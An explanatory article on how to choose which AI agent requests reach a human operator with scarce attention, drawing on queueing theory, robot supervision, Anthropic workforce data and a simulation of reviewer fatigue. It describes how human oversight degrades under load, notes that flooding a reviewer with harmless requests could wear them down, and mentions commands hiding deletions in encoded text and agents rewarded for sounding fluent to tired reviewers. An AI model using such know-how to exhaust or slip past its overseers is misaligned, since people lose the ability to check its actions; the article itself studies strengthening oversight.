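# Choosing which decisions to put before a human operator whose attention is scarce

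## Why an operator of many agents cannot look at every decision

An AI agent carries out a task without instructions for each step. The task might be writing and running code, searching records, sending messages or steering a robot. One person, the operator, can set many agents to work in a morning, and then answers their questions, approves their actions and remains responsible for all of them. Together the agents make far more decisions than the operator can consider, so someone must choose, case by case or by writing a rule, whether the operator sees each one now, later or never. Research on that choice draws on decision theory, the mathematics of queues, the supervision of robots and the psychology of interruption.

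An operator of many agents does not have time for every decision, so choosing among them is unavoidable. Suppose twenty agents each raise three questions an hour, and the operator needs two minutes to read and settle each one. Answering them all would take two hours of the operator's time in every hour. Quicker answers raise the number of agents one operator can serve, but there is still a limit. At thirty seconds a question, twenty agents take up half of every hour, and forty take up all of it.

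### Two agents stop at once

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in which two agents working for the same person have both paused with a question. One is compiling a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone to use for the start and end of each day. The other is writing a shop's checkout and asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

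Each of these questions is a request, meaning a decision that an agent puts to the operator. Actions awaiting approval and calls for help are also requests. The default action is what the agent does if no person looks at the decision or answers in time. Here the default is to wait, which does no damage but gets nothing done. A designer could instead have the first agent adopt head office's time zone, note the assumption at the top of the report and carry on. The second agent could build the checkout to refuse combined discounts until someone decides otherwise.

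The operator's attention budget is the time available for requests in a given period, such as the six minutes before a meeting. Six minutes is probably enough for two questions. If the agents raise thirty, the operator can't answer them all, and the agents will take the default action on most of them. The harm a wrong default would do then matters a good deal. If an agent picks the wrong time zone for a sales report, some evening sales land on the wrong day and somebody reruns the report. If a live checkout applies the wrong discount rule, the shop undercharges or annoys its customers until somebody notices.

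The operator's queue shows only the decisions that agents ask about. An agent that picks a time zone without asking has made the same kind of decision, but it never appears there. A rule that covers only requests therefore leaves agents that never ask unreviewed.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues against sending an operator every action that looks risky. It compares two imaginary guards, programs that stop an agent's action and call for human approval. One sends its reviewer five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. The routine approvals among the five hundred use up the attention that the reviewer will need for the one dangerous action. In the paper's model, the system is therefore safest when the guard refers only some actions. This result comes from modelling on scored data, not experiments on people, so it shows how more review could make a system less safe, but not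 how much review is too much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster than people can review, and warns that this can persist unnoticed well before anything visibly fails. It is hard to notice because people keep approving actions, even though their approvals no longer mean much.

### Need, worth, order and timing

Discussions of this subject often conflate four questions: whether a decision needs human review, how valuable that review would be, whose request the operator should answer first, and when to interrupt the operator.

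Whether an agent needs to ask a question depends on where the answer is. The company's existing reports probably already use a time zone, so an agent that opens them has no reason to ask which one to use. Wang and colleagues make the same point about coding agents, whose questions about intended behaviour may have answers in the project's tests or issue history. The discount rule, however, is a commercial choice, and if nobody at the shop has made it, the agent can't find the answer by searching.

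A decision can need a person and still not be worth much of that person's time. The colours of a chart, for example, may depend entirely on the operator's taste but not deserve ten seconds. Conversely, an agent may be quite capable of deciding whether to delete a database table, but human review is still worthwhile because the rare mistake is permanent. The value of review is the loss the operator can expect to avoid by looking at a decision instead of leaving it to the default action. If the checkout agent guesses the discount rule correctly nine times in ten, and a wrong guess costs the shop $2,000 before anyone catches it, a review that always corrects a wrong guess is worth about $200. If the default is instead a polite refusal that is wrong equally often but costs the shop $300 in lost sales each time, the same review is worth about $30.

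To decide which request to answer first, the operator has to compare all the requests that are waiting. The discount question may involve more money, but if the checkout opens next week and the sales report goes to a director at noon, the operator should answer the time zone question first. The agents can't settle the order individually, because Wang and colleagues prove, for a model in which agents can search for an answer or ask, that no score computed from a single task always picks the right request.

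Even the request at the head of the queue may not justify interrupting an operator who is ten minutes from finishing some difficult debugging. *Relic* (2026), a paper on long-lived organisations of agents, separates what deserves human attention from when the human can give it. Until the operator is available, the agents can stop, slow down, carry on, or carry on with everything except irreversible steps.

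An operator cannot tell from a single "high priority" label whether the agent is stuck, a lot of money is at stake, a deadline is near, or the request justifies stopping all other work.

### From information overload to agents

Discussions of this problem usually start with Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist. In a 1971 essay on designing organisations for an information-rich world, Simon observed that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so plentiful information makes attention scarce and an organisation has to ration it. He concluded that a computer relieves the people around it only if it takes in more information than it passes on, which fits agents rather well. An agent meets this condition when it reads a thousand files and asks one question, but not when it turns a one-line instruction into forty pages for somebody to check.

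Engineers ran into the same shortage when they put one person in charge of several robots. Wang and colleagues trace some of this work. In 2002 Scerri and colleagues modelled agents that can hand a decision to a person and take it back, since nobody knows how soon the person will reply. In 2022 Cai and colleagues studied how to direct an operator's time to where it speeds up the work most, when robots can finish a task alone but finish it faster with help. In research on desktop software, Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, regarded human attention as the scarcest commodity in computing. He argued in 1999 that a program should weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks before it acts for a user or engages one.

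Most of that earlier work assumed that person and machine take turns. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that this assumption no longer holds for agents that run for hours or days, because they may make the consequential choice when nobody is watching. Foster says the operator's job therefore changes from giving commands to allocating attention, and a policy for referring decisions to the operator has to balance the delay and distraction of asking against the risk of an irreversible error. Foster proposes this as a research agenda and does not measure how scarce operators' attention is.

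### What Anthropic found among its own staff

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the workforce of the company that makes the Claude models. According to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), they used employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output for different jobs, staff surveys, calendars, message patterns, hiring interviewers' notes, and conversations with 17 employees.

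By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions, which employees start and direct themselves, were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked, and nineteen in the research departments. Park explains that employee hours are the headcount multiplied by a 40-hour week, so the ratio is too high if people at Anthropic work longer than that. Agent hours include the time of any subordinate agents that a session launches. They exclude waits of more than thirty minutes, but may well include shorter pauses.

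Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input, according to the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The title quotes an employee.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. They converted the output of the interactive sessions from tokens (the fragments of text a language model produces) into words at 0.75 words per token, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department and compares them with a 40-hour week.

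| Department | Hours of reading per person per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At the assumed speed, 424 hours of reading comes to more than six million words. A week has only 168 hours, and an engineer who did nothing but read for a full working week would finish less than a tenth of the text. Nobody needs to read it all, and much of it is presumably code and working notes that no one would read at the pace of prose. The estimate is best taken as a measure of how much an operator must leave unread. It doesn't measure how many important choices the text contains, which could be five or five hundred.

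Employees responded by building things to manage their agents, such as specifications for runs with several agents, agents that review other agents' output, and monitors for agent pipelines. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". Some employees built what can be called a triage agent, an AI system that sorts other agents' requests before a person sees them. Meta-work grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Dominguez (2026) in *The Agent Workforce Kit*. Hochstein notes that it reached 29% in the infrastructure group. An automatic classifier produced the company-wide numbers from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so they are shares of sessions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) presents the 22% as a share of employees' time, which these data don't support.

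One engineer complained that agents behave as if "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency", and that they voice this with the same concern as a child who has cut a finger and is bleeding. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, attributes this to the agents' poor picture of the person they work with. They lack information about what the engineer is doing or trying to achieve, so they cannot judge when to interrupt. If every request sounds urgent, the operator must open each one to find out whether it is, which uses much of the attention that a ranking was supposed to save.

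### How far the figures reach

All of this evidence comes from one unusual company, Anthropic, which sells the agents in question. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an employee on the "eternal pressure" there to move fast and use Claude for everything. The company tripled in size within a year. It has released no raw data, as Park points out, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Bot Mutiny relays a Guardian article, published when the newspaper thought Anthropic might list its shares within weeks, in which outside researchers question the motives behind the study and its framing. These facts don't make the numbers wrong, but they do make them a poor guide to how much agents wait at an insurer or a hospital.

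The 80% figure is also hard to interpret because it is a share of elapsed time, which includes time when the operator is away. The thirty-minute limit that Park describes applies to the count of agent hours. Unless a similar limit applies to the waiting share, a session left open overnight adds many hours of waiting while the operator is asleep. Meetings would have the same effect, and the median employee now spends 20% more time in them than a year ago.

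Even if agents were known to wait exactly 80% of the time, that would not mean anything had gone wrong. Hochstein remarks that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether it matters to the business that agents stay busy, and often it probably does not. Five sessions that each wait 80% of the time do as much work between them as one session that never waits. If an idle session costs almost nothing, it makes sense for an operator to open five, because one will usually be ready when the operator is. Dominguez reports that code commits per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level while the agents were doing this waiting. Dominguez trusts that number less than the others, but it gives little reason to think that idle agents held engineers back.

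Waiting does harm when somebody needs the result. A request's delay cost is the loss for each unit of time it goes unanswered. On Friday evening, the delay cost is close to zero for a sales report that nobody will open before Monday. If a checkout is already charging customers the wrong price, the loss grows with every sale. An operator who tries to keep all the agents busy will treat these two requests alike, and will tend to give more attention to whichever agent stops most often.

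## Measuring how much attention there is to spend

Before rationing an operator's time, a designer needs to know how much of it there is and how much the agents already use. The simplest measure is utilisation, the share of the operator's available time that requests take up. It is the number of requests an hour multiplied by the service time, then divided by the minutes per hour the operator has for requests. Service time is how long the operator takes to settle one request, including the reading needed to understand it. Eight requests an hour at five minutes each take 40 minutes, which is 67% utilisation for an operator who does nothing else and 100% for one who keeps 20 minutes of every hour for other work.

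### How many agents one person can run

Robotics researchers asked how many robots one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it working properly again.

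fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If each agent runs for 18 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the fan-out is 10. While one agent runs, the operator can help nine others for two minutes each before the first needs help again.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat this number as an upper bound that applies only to identical robots that work independently. For a mixed team, they check whether each robot can tolerate neglect for as long as the operator needs to deal with all the others. For example, in a team of ten, nine robots might work unaided for an hour while the tenth goes wrong after five minutes. If dealing with the nine takes 18 minutes, the operator can't run that team, even though its average neglect time is high.

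Fan-out is partly a choice, because it depends on the level of performance chosen as acceptable. An operator who tolerates rougher work can leave each agent alone for longer. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot also gains neglect time by driving more slowly, which doesn't help if the aim is to reach a target. They also found that people who distrust a robot step in sooner. A fan-out of ten therefore means little without a measure of how much work the ten agents do and how well they do it.

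Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of neglect times for coding agents. It measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If every turn and every user reply took 45 seconds, one person could run two agents. With 45-minute turns and five-minute replies, the formula gives ten. Agents have become more capable since then, so turns may well be longer now.

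Interaction time is harder to measure, because nobody can see when a person starts thinking about a robot. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out directly. An experimenter can add robots until the team stops getting more done, or give the operator too many robots and count how many are working properly at any moment. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, then solve the equation for interaction effort. The method is still in use. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality control table for drones, used pilot tests to estimate that each drone needs attention about every 263 seconds, and used the resulting fan-out to choose fleet sizes of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

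### What waiting and switching take away

Ten agents that each need two minutes in every twenty would occupy the operator completely. The formula also assumes that no two agents need attention at the same time, and that the operator notices each one immediately and remembers what it was doing, which real operators do far less reliably.

Olsen and Goodrich divide the effort of an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and turning the plan into instructions. Choosing and understanding both get harder as the number of robots grows. They think understanding the situation is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. Software can choose the next robot for the operator, but the operator may then take longer to understand the situation because they don't know why the software picked that robot. Someone supervising a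 coding agent makes the same kind of effort when they reopen a session from two hours ago and read back to find out which of three approaches the agent settled on. Crandall and colleagues add that a robot's performance can keep falling while the operator catches up, so the operator has to switch to it early.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) measured how long simulated unmanned aircraft waited for their operator. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four aircraft through two half-hour missions, one with seven events that called for replanning and the other with 13. Waits averaged 82 seconds when the operator was working out the aircraft's problem, 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another aircraft, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that the aircraft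 needed anything. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one.

Cummings and Mitchell add the time in the queue and the unnoticed time to the interaction time in the fan-out formula. In the example with 18 and 2 minutes, one minute of such waiting lowers fan-out from 10 to 7. In their data, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that supported the operator. The 36% loss occurred with the most automated version, in which the aircraft armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

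One version highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. The people who used it struggled because they spent so long smoothing out the predicted schedule that they overlooked aircraft already in trouble. Only three people tried each version, so the experiment can't rank the versions reliably, but it is still a useful warning to anyone designing a dashboard for an operator of agents.

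Software agents can notify the operator when they stop, which should remove much of the unnoticed waiting. But this doesn't help when an agent has misunderstood its task and keeps working.

### Why queues grow sharply near full load

Even an operator who notices everything and switches instantly will keep agents waiting, because requests arrive irregularly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* gives the standard result for a single server when arrivals and service times are both random:

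average time from arrival to answer = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

An operator whose mean service time is five minutes can settle 12 requests an hour. The formula then gives these averages:

| Requests an hour | Utilisation | Average time from arrival to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 67% | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | 120 minutes |

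If an operator can handle 12 requests an hour, going from six an hour to eight adds five minutes to the wait, while going from 11 to 11.5 adds an hour. This is because the operator needs spare time to catch up when several requests arrive close together. At eight an hour there is room for four more, so the backlog soon clears, but at 11 there is room for only one. Quiet spells don't make up for this, since the operator can't answer questions that no agent has asked yet.

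Some requests wait far longer than the average. Queueing notes from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, show that at 95% utilisation, 35% of requests wait more than twenty mean service times before anyone starts on them. If requests take five minutes on average, that is more than 100 minutes. At 80% utilisation, only 2% wait that long.

By the same arithmetic, small savings in reading time are valuable to a busy operator. At 11 requests an hour, cutting the mean service time from five minutes to four reduces the average time to an answer from 60 minutes to 15.

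The formula assumes that requests keep coming however long the queue is. That isn't quite right if every agent stops until it gets an answer, because a stopped agent makes no further requests. Engineers have a standard model for a fixed group of machines that share one repairer. In that model, if ten agents run for an average of 18 minutes between requests and each request takes an average of two minutes to answer, the operator's utilisation is 83%. Each agent waits about four minutes for its two minutes of help, and an average of 7.5 agents are running, compared with nine if no agent ever had to wait. If the operator starts new agents whenever others stop, stopped agents no longer limit the number of requests, and the queue can grow much as the table shows.

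Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. For an operator who can settle 12 requests an hour, that is a little over eight requests an hour. The evidence comes from people controlling vehicles, so 70% is a sensible starting point for people overseeing agents, rather than an established limit.

### When one cause makes many agents ask at once

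Low average utilisation doesn't protect an operator from a surge. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn manipulation tasks, extrapolates from tests on single robots that one operator looking after ten would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages don't limit how many robots call for help at once or how long they wait. The queueing formula has the same weakness, because it treats each request as independent of the others.

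On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers lost power at one point, and that videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a person to confirm that their choice is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a power outage, which caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. A backlog built up, and the slow answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

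The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports from a later hearing that at least three Waymo cars also got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews on their way to two fires. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, so the people trying to get the cars moved had to wait.

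Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or of staff answering them, so outsiders can't work out the load. Even an operator whose average load is manageable can fall hours behind after a burst of requests. In a made-up case, an operator who can settle 12 requests an hour normally receives six. Then a shared service breaks and 40 agents ask about it at once, adding 200 minutes of work. Because the ordinary requests keep arriving, the operator reduces the backlog by only six requests an hour and needs nearly seven hours to clear it. With a normal load of nine an hour, it would take more than thirteen. Clearing everything within the first hour would take about four operators.

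Few organisations will pay three people to wait for that hour. A cheaper reserve is staff who normally do other work and can answer requests in an emergency, provided they know the agents well enough. *Reverse to Advance* proposes staggering the robots' work so that fewer of them need help at the same time, but it doesn't test the idea. When the 40 requests have one cause, the best remedy is often to notice it, because the operator can then settle them all with one decision.

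Waymo is also addressing the common cause of the requests by giving the whole fleet information about power outages, so that cars can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. This removes human checks along with the requests, and Waymo does not report how often those checks had prevented a mistake.

In a surge, most agents take the default action, so it has to stay safe for hours, even when every agent takes it at once. Waiting in a traffic lane doesn't meet that requirement. During the outage, Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

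### Whether the operator still notices

An operator may have time to open every request and still miss the one that matters. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

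If the same rates held for an operator's requests, which is a large assumption, ten dangerous actions among 1,000 requests would lead to about three misses. If a filter removed 900 harmless requests and kept all ten dangerous ones, the operator would miss between one and two. If the filter also wrongly discarded one of the ten, the total would be about 2.4 misses, including the discarded one, which is still slightly better than showing the operator everything. By this estimate, a harmless request not only takes a minute to read but also makes the operator more likely to miss the next dangerous one.

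Process plants have struggled with too many alarms for decades, and their engineers have set limits. Under EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, and ISA-18.2, an American standard, about one alarm every ten minutes per operator is acceptable over the long run, and about two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. These limits come from experience in control rooms, so they don't transfer directly to an office where one approval means reading 300 lines of code. But they show that an industry can limit how often its systems interrupt a person and hold designers to that limit.

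Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually wears down the abilities it requires. People grow careless about approvals, and over months they lose practice at the underlying work and, with it, the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made an early version of this argument in 1983, when she observed that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare moments when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if developers train agents on user approvals, tired reviewers who accept anything fluent would reward agents for sounding fluent.

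Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from studies of automation in general and of chatbot users. Its practical contribution is a list of warning signs that an organisation can look for in its own records:

- review time falls while the approval rate stays the same
- complicated work gets no more review time than simple work
- the operator disagrees with the agents less and less often
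- the operator stops asking for more information when the stakes rise

Most of these signs could have an innocent explanation. For example, an operator may disagree less because the agents have improved. Planted errors are more direct evidence, because the organisation knows the right answer and can see whether the operator catches the error. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working just to score well on the measure.

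In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

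That is plausible, but the data can't establish it. An interruption shows that somebody was watching at that moment, but not whether anybody was watching during the other 91% of turns. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic notes, and new users start with manual approval because it is the default. Automatic approval cuts the operator's measured load to almost nothing, even though the agent makes as many decisions as before. A manager who looks only at utilisation would conclude that the operator has plenty of attention to spare.

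### What happened when code output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with.

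| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks very much as if reviewers have a fixed capacity for careful review and handle the extra load by clicking "approve". But a reviewer can read carefully and still approve without commenting, so the comment count understates how much people read.

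Surprisingly, code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The reviews that disappeared may have been catching little, in which case the company was right to drop them, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same problems. The damage may also take longer to appear, and He and colleagues had no data on incidents or on how hard the code has become to maintain. Their results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show how useful the human reviews were.

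Public code on GitHub shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI authorship got a human review throughout the period, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. But it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before any agents were detectable in the data, so agents can't explain all of the group's low rate. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 reviewers, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

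### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, the paper with the two imaginary guards, varies the number of requests in a simulation and counts the dangerous ones that get through, which none of the studies above does. Its author, the independent researcher Emre Turan, wrote down 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately hard to classify. Whether installing a software package was safe depended on the package. Some commands hid a deletion in encoded text, and a dozen looked alarming but were harmless.

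Turan then had a language model label the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time. These results show that a different attitude to risk is enough to change many of the labels, but not how often human reviewers would disagree, since all three reviewers were AI personas.

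In the simulation, a guard gives each action a risk score, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. It refers every action that reaches a threshold to a reviewer. On this difficult set, the guard could avoid letting any dangerous action through only by referring practically all the safe ones too, so a great deal depends on the reviewer. Turan assumes that the reviewer's reliability follows this curve:

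reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60% at the 45th. It levels off at 20% from the 65th review onward. Turan tried three capacities and looked for the referral rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

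| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the guard sends the best share of actions to the reviewer, it lets a few dangerous ones through unseen, but the reviewer is fresher for the rest. The model also implies that anyone who can generate enough harmless requests could deliberately wear a reviewer down.

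The study simulates both the fatigue and the reviewer. Turan chose the fatigue curve's shape, slope and floor, and states that the result follows directly from those assumptions. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never takes a break. The mix of actions is also unusual because 83 of the 125 (66%) count as dangerous, a share close to the best referral rates in the table. If one action in a hundred were dangerous, the best rate would probably be far lower, so 64% is not a suitable general target.

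Turan proposes fitting the curve to real reviewers and repeating the agreement test with people. Such a study would need to randomly assign reviewers to light and heavy loads, keep the mix of actions the same, and record which known dangerous actions each reviewer catches and when in the session. It would also need to count the harmless actions they refuse, because a tired reviewer might start refusing everything. Including breaks would show how quickly people recover, and several weeks of data would help separate tiredness from loss of skill. The study would need to vary the length of requests separately from their number, since forty one-line questions and forty long code changes are unlikely to tire people equally.

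All this is slow because real danger is rare. If one request in a hundred is dangerous and a reviewer handles 200 a day, 50 dangerous ones take 25 working days to appear. Experimenters can save time by planting more dangerous requests, but if Wolfe's result carries over, reviewers will then get better at spotting them, and the study will underestimate how often reviewers miss them in ordinary work.

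## Estimating what a human look at a decision is worth

The worth of a review depends on the reviewer as well as on the decision, because a tired or badly informed operator can approve a wrong decision. Let p be the probability that the default action is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and r the probability that the operator would notice the error and correct it.

If nobody looks, the expected loss is p × L. If the operator looks, an error still gets through with probability 1 − r, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − r) × L. Looking therefore reduces the expected loss by p × r × L. However, the operator may overrule a default that was right, and the interruption harms whatever the operator was doing before.

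value of review = (p × r × L) − harm from wrong corrections − interruption cost

The value of a review is the loss it prevents minus the harm from wrong corrections, and that harm is easy to forget. Suppose an agent proposes a refund that has a 10% chance of being wrong, an error costs $200, and the operator catches 90% of errors. The review prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.9 × $200 = $18. If the operator also refuses one in five correct refunds, and each refusal costs $100 in lost business, the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.2 × $100 = $18, so the review has no net value.

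The formula is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966, and apply it to agents that can ask a user questions:

value of a question = expected result of acting after the answer − expected result of acting now

The agent considers each possible answer, works out the best action it could then take, and weights the results by how likely each answer is. It asks only if the value of asking exceeds the burden on the user. A more common method, asking whenever the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested both on a mixture of two guessing games, in which naming an animal earned one point and diagnosing an illness earned ten. When the burden of asking was set low, their value-based method scored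 14.14 and the best threshold scored 11.49. The experimenters supplied the payoffs, but an agent at work would have to estimate them.

An operator with a queue must also consider how long each review takes. Dividing a review's value by the minutes it takes gives a value per minute, which can be used to compare a one-minute question with a 25-minute code review.

### Six decisions and thirty minutes

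Suppose six requests are waiting and the operator has 30 minutes. To keep the arithmetic short, this example leaves out wrong corrections and the downside of interruptions.

| Decision | p | L | r | Minutes | Value of review | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pay a new supplier | 0.05 | $20,000 | 0.80 | 10 | $800 | $80 |
| B: wording of a release note | 0.40 | $50 | 0.90 | 2 | $18 | $9 |
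| C: delete an old database | 0.02 | $100,000 | 0.05 | 25 | $100 | $4 |
| D: time zone of a report | 0.50 | $400 | 0.95 | 1 | $190 | $190 |
| E: merge a large code change | 0.12 | $5,000 | 0.50 | 25 | $300 | $12 |
| F: a refund | 0.10 | $200 | 0.90 | 3 | $18 | $6 |

The operator takes the requests in order and skips any that no longer fit into the time left.

| Ranking by | Requests reviewed | Minutes used | Expected loss avoided |
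|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (p) | D, B, E | 28 | $508 |
| Loss (L) | C, D, F | 29 | $308 |
| Value per minute | D, A, B, F | 16 | $1,026 |

Ranking by uncertainty puts the release note second, although a clumsy sentence costs only $50. The code change then takes 25 minutes, and the supplier payment goes out unchecked. Ranking by loss makes the operator spend most of the half hour on the database, where they have almost no chance of spotting a mistake. Ranking by p times L still puts the database first, with an expected loss of $2,000, and the operator still avoids only $308.

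Ranking by value per minute leaves 14 minutes for other work, because neither of the two remaining reviews fits. This method isn't always the best choice when reviews are long. With 35 minutes, it would pick the same four requests and avoid $1,026, while reviewing A and E would fill the time exactly and avoid $1,100. When most requests take a minute or two, the difference is small and ranking is good enough.

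### A review that barely reduces the risk

The database decision ranks last in value per minute, but it is the most dangerous in the queue, with an expected loss of $2,000, more than the other five decisions combined. Its low value of review means that a look from this operator would achieve little, and treating that as permission to go ahead would be a serious mistake.

The agent could make the action reversible by taking the database offline and keeping a full copy for 90 days. If restoring it would cost $500, the expected loss falls from $2,000 to $10. That saves nearly twice as much as all four reviews, but it requires some storage, and somebody must check beforehand that the copy can be restored.

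The other remedy is to hold the deletion until somebody can judge it. The agent could list every program that read from the database in the past year and send it to the person who runs them. If this raises r from 0.05 to 0.9, the same 25-minute review is worth $1,800, or $72 a minute, and moves up to third place. Deleting an old database can usually wait, since the delay costs little.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends much the same for coding agents. When nobody is available to answer, it would limit agents to actions they can undo, such as work on isolated copies, and require explicit approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders.

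### Questions whose answers change nothing

An agent can be very uncertain about a fact that has no bearing on what it should do. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks to test whether agents can tell which uncertainties matter to the decision. In each task, an operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records, and an optimisation program calculates how much the agent's plan could lose by ignoring each one.

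In one task, the agent chooses a recipe for candy. At the true price of glucose syrup, the best possible profit falls from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. The price of maltose does change the best recipe. An operator who judges requests by the dollar amounts in them would treat both as important.

The four language models in the test were not much better at this. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the plan, and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't. Tang and colleagues simulated the operator, adjusting the simulation to match 79 sessions with real people. These results suggest that an agent's decision to ask is weak evidence that the answer matters.

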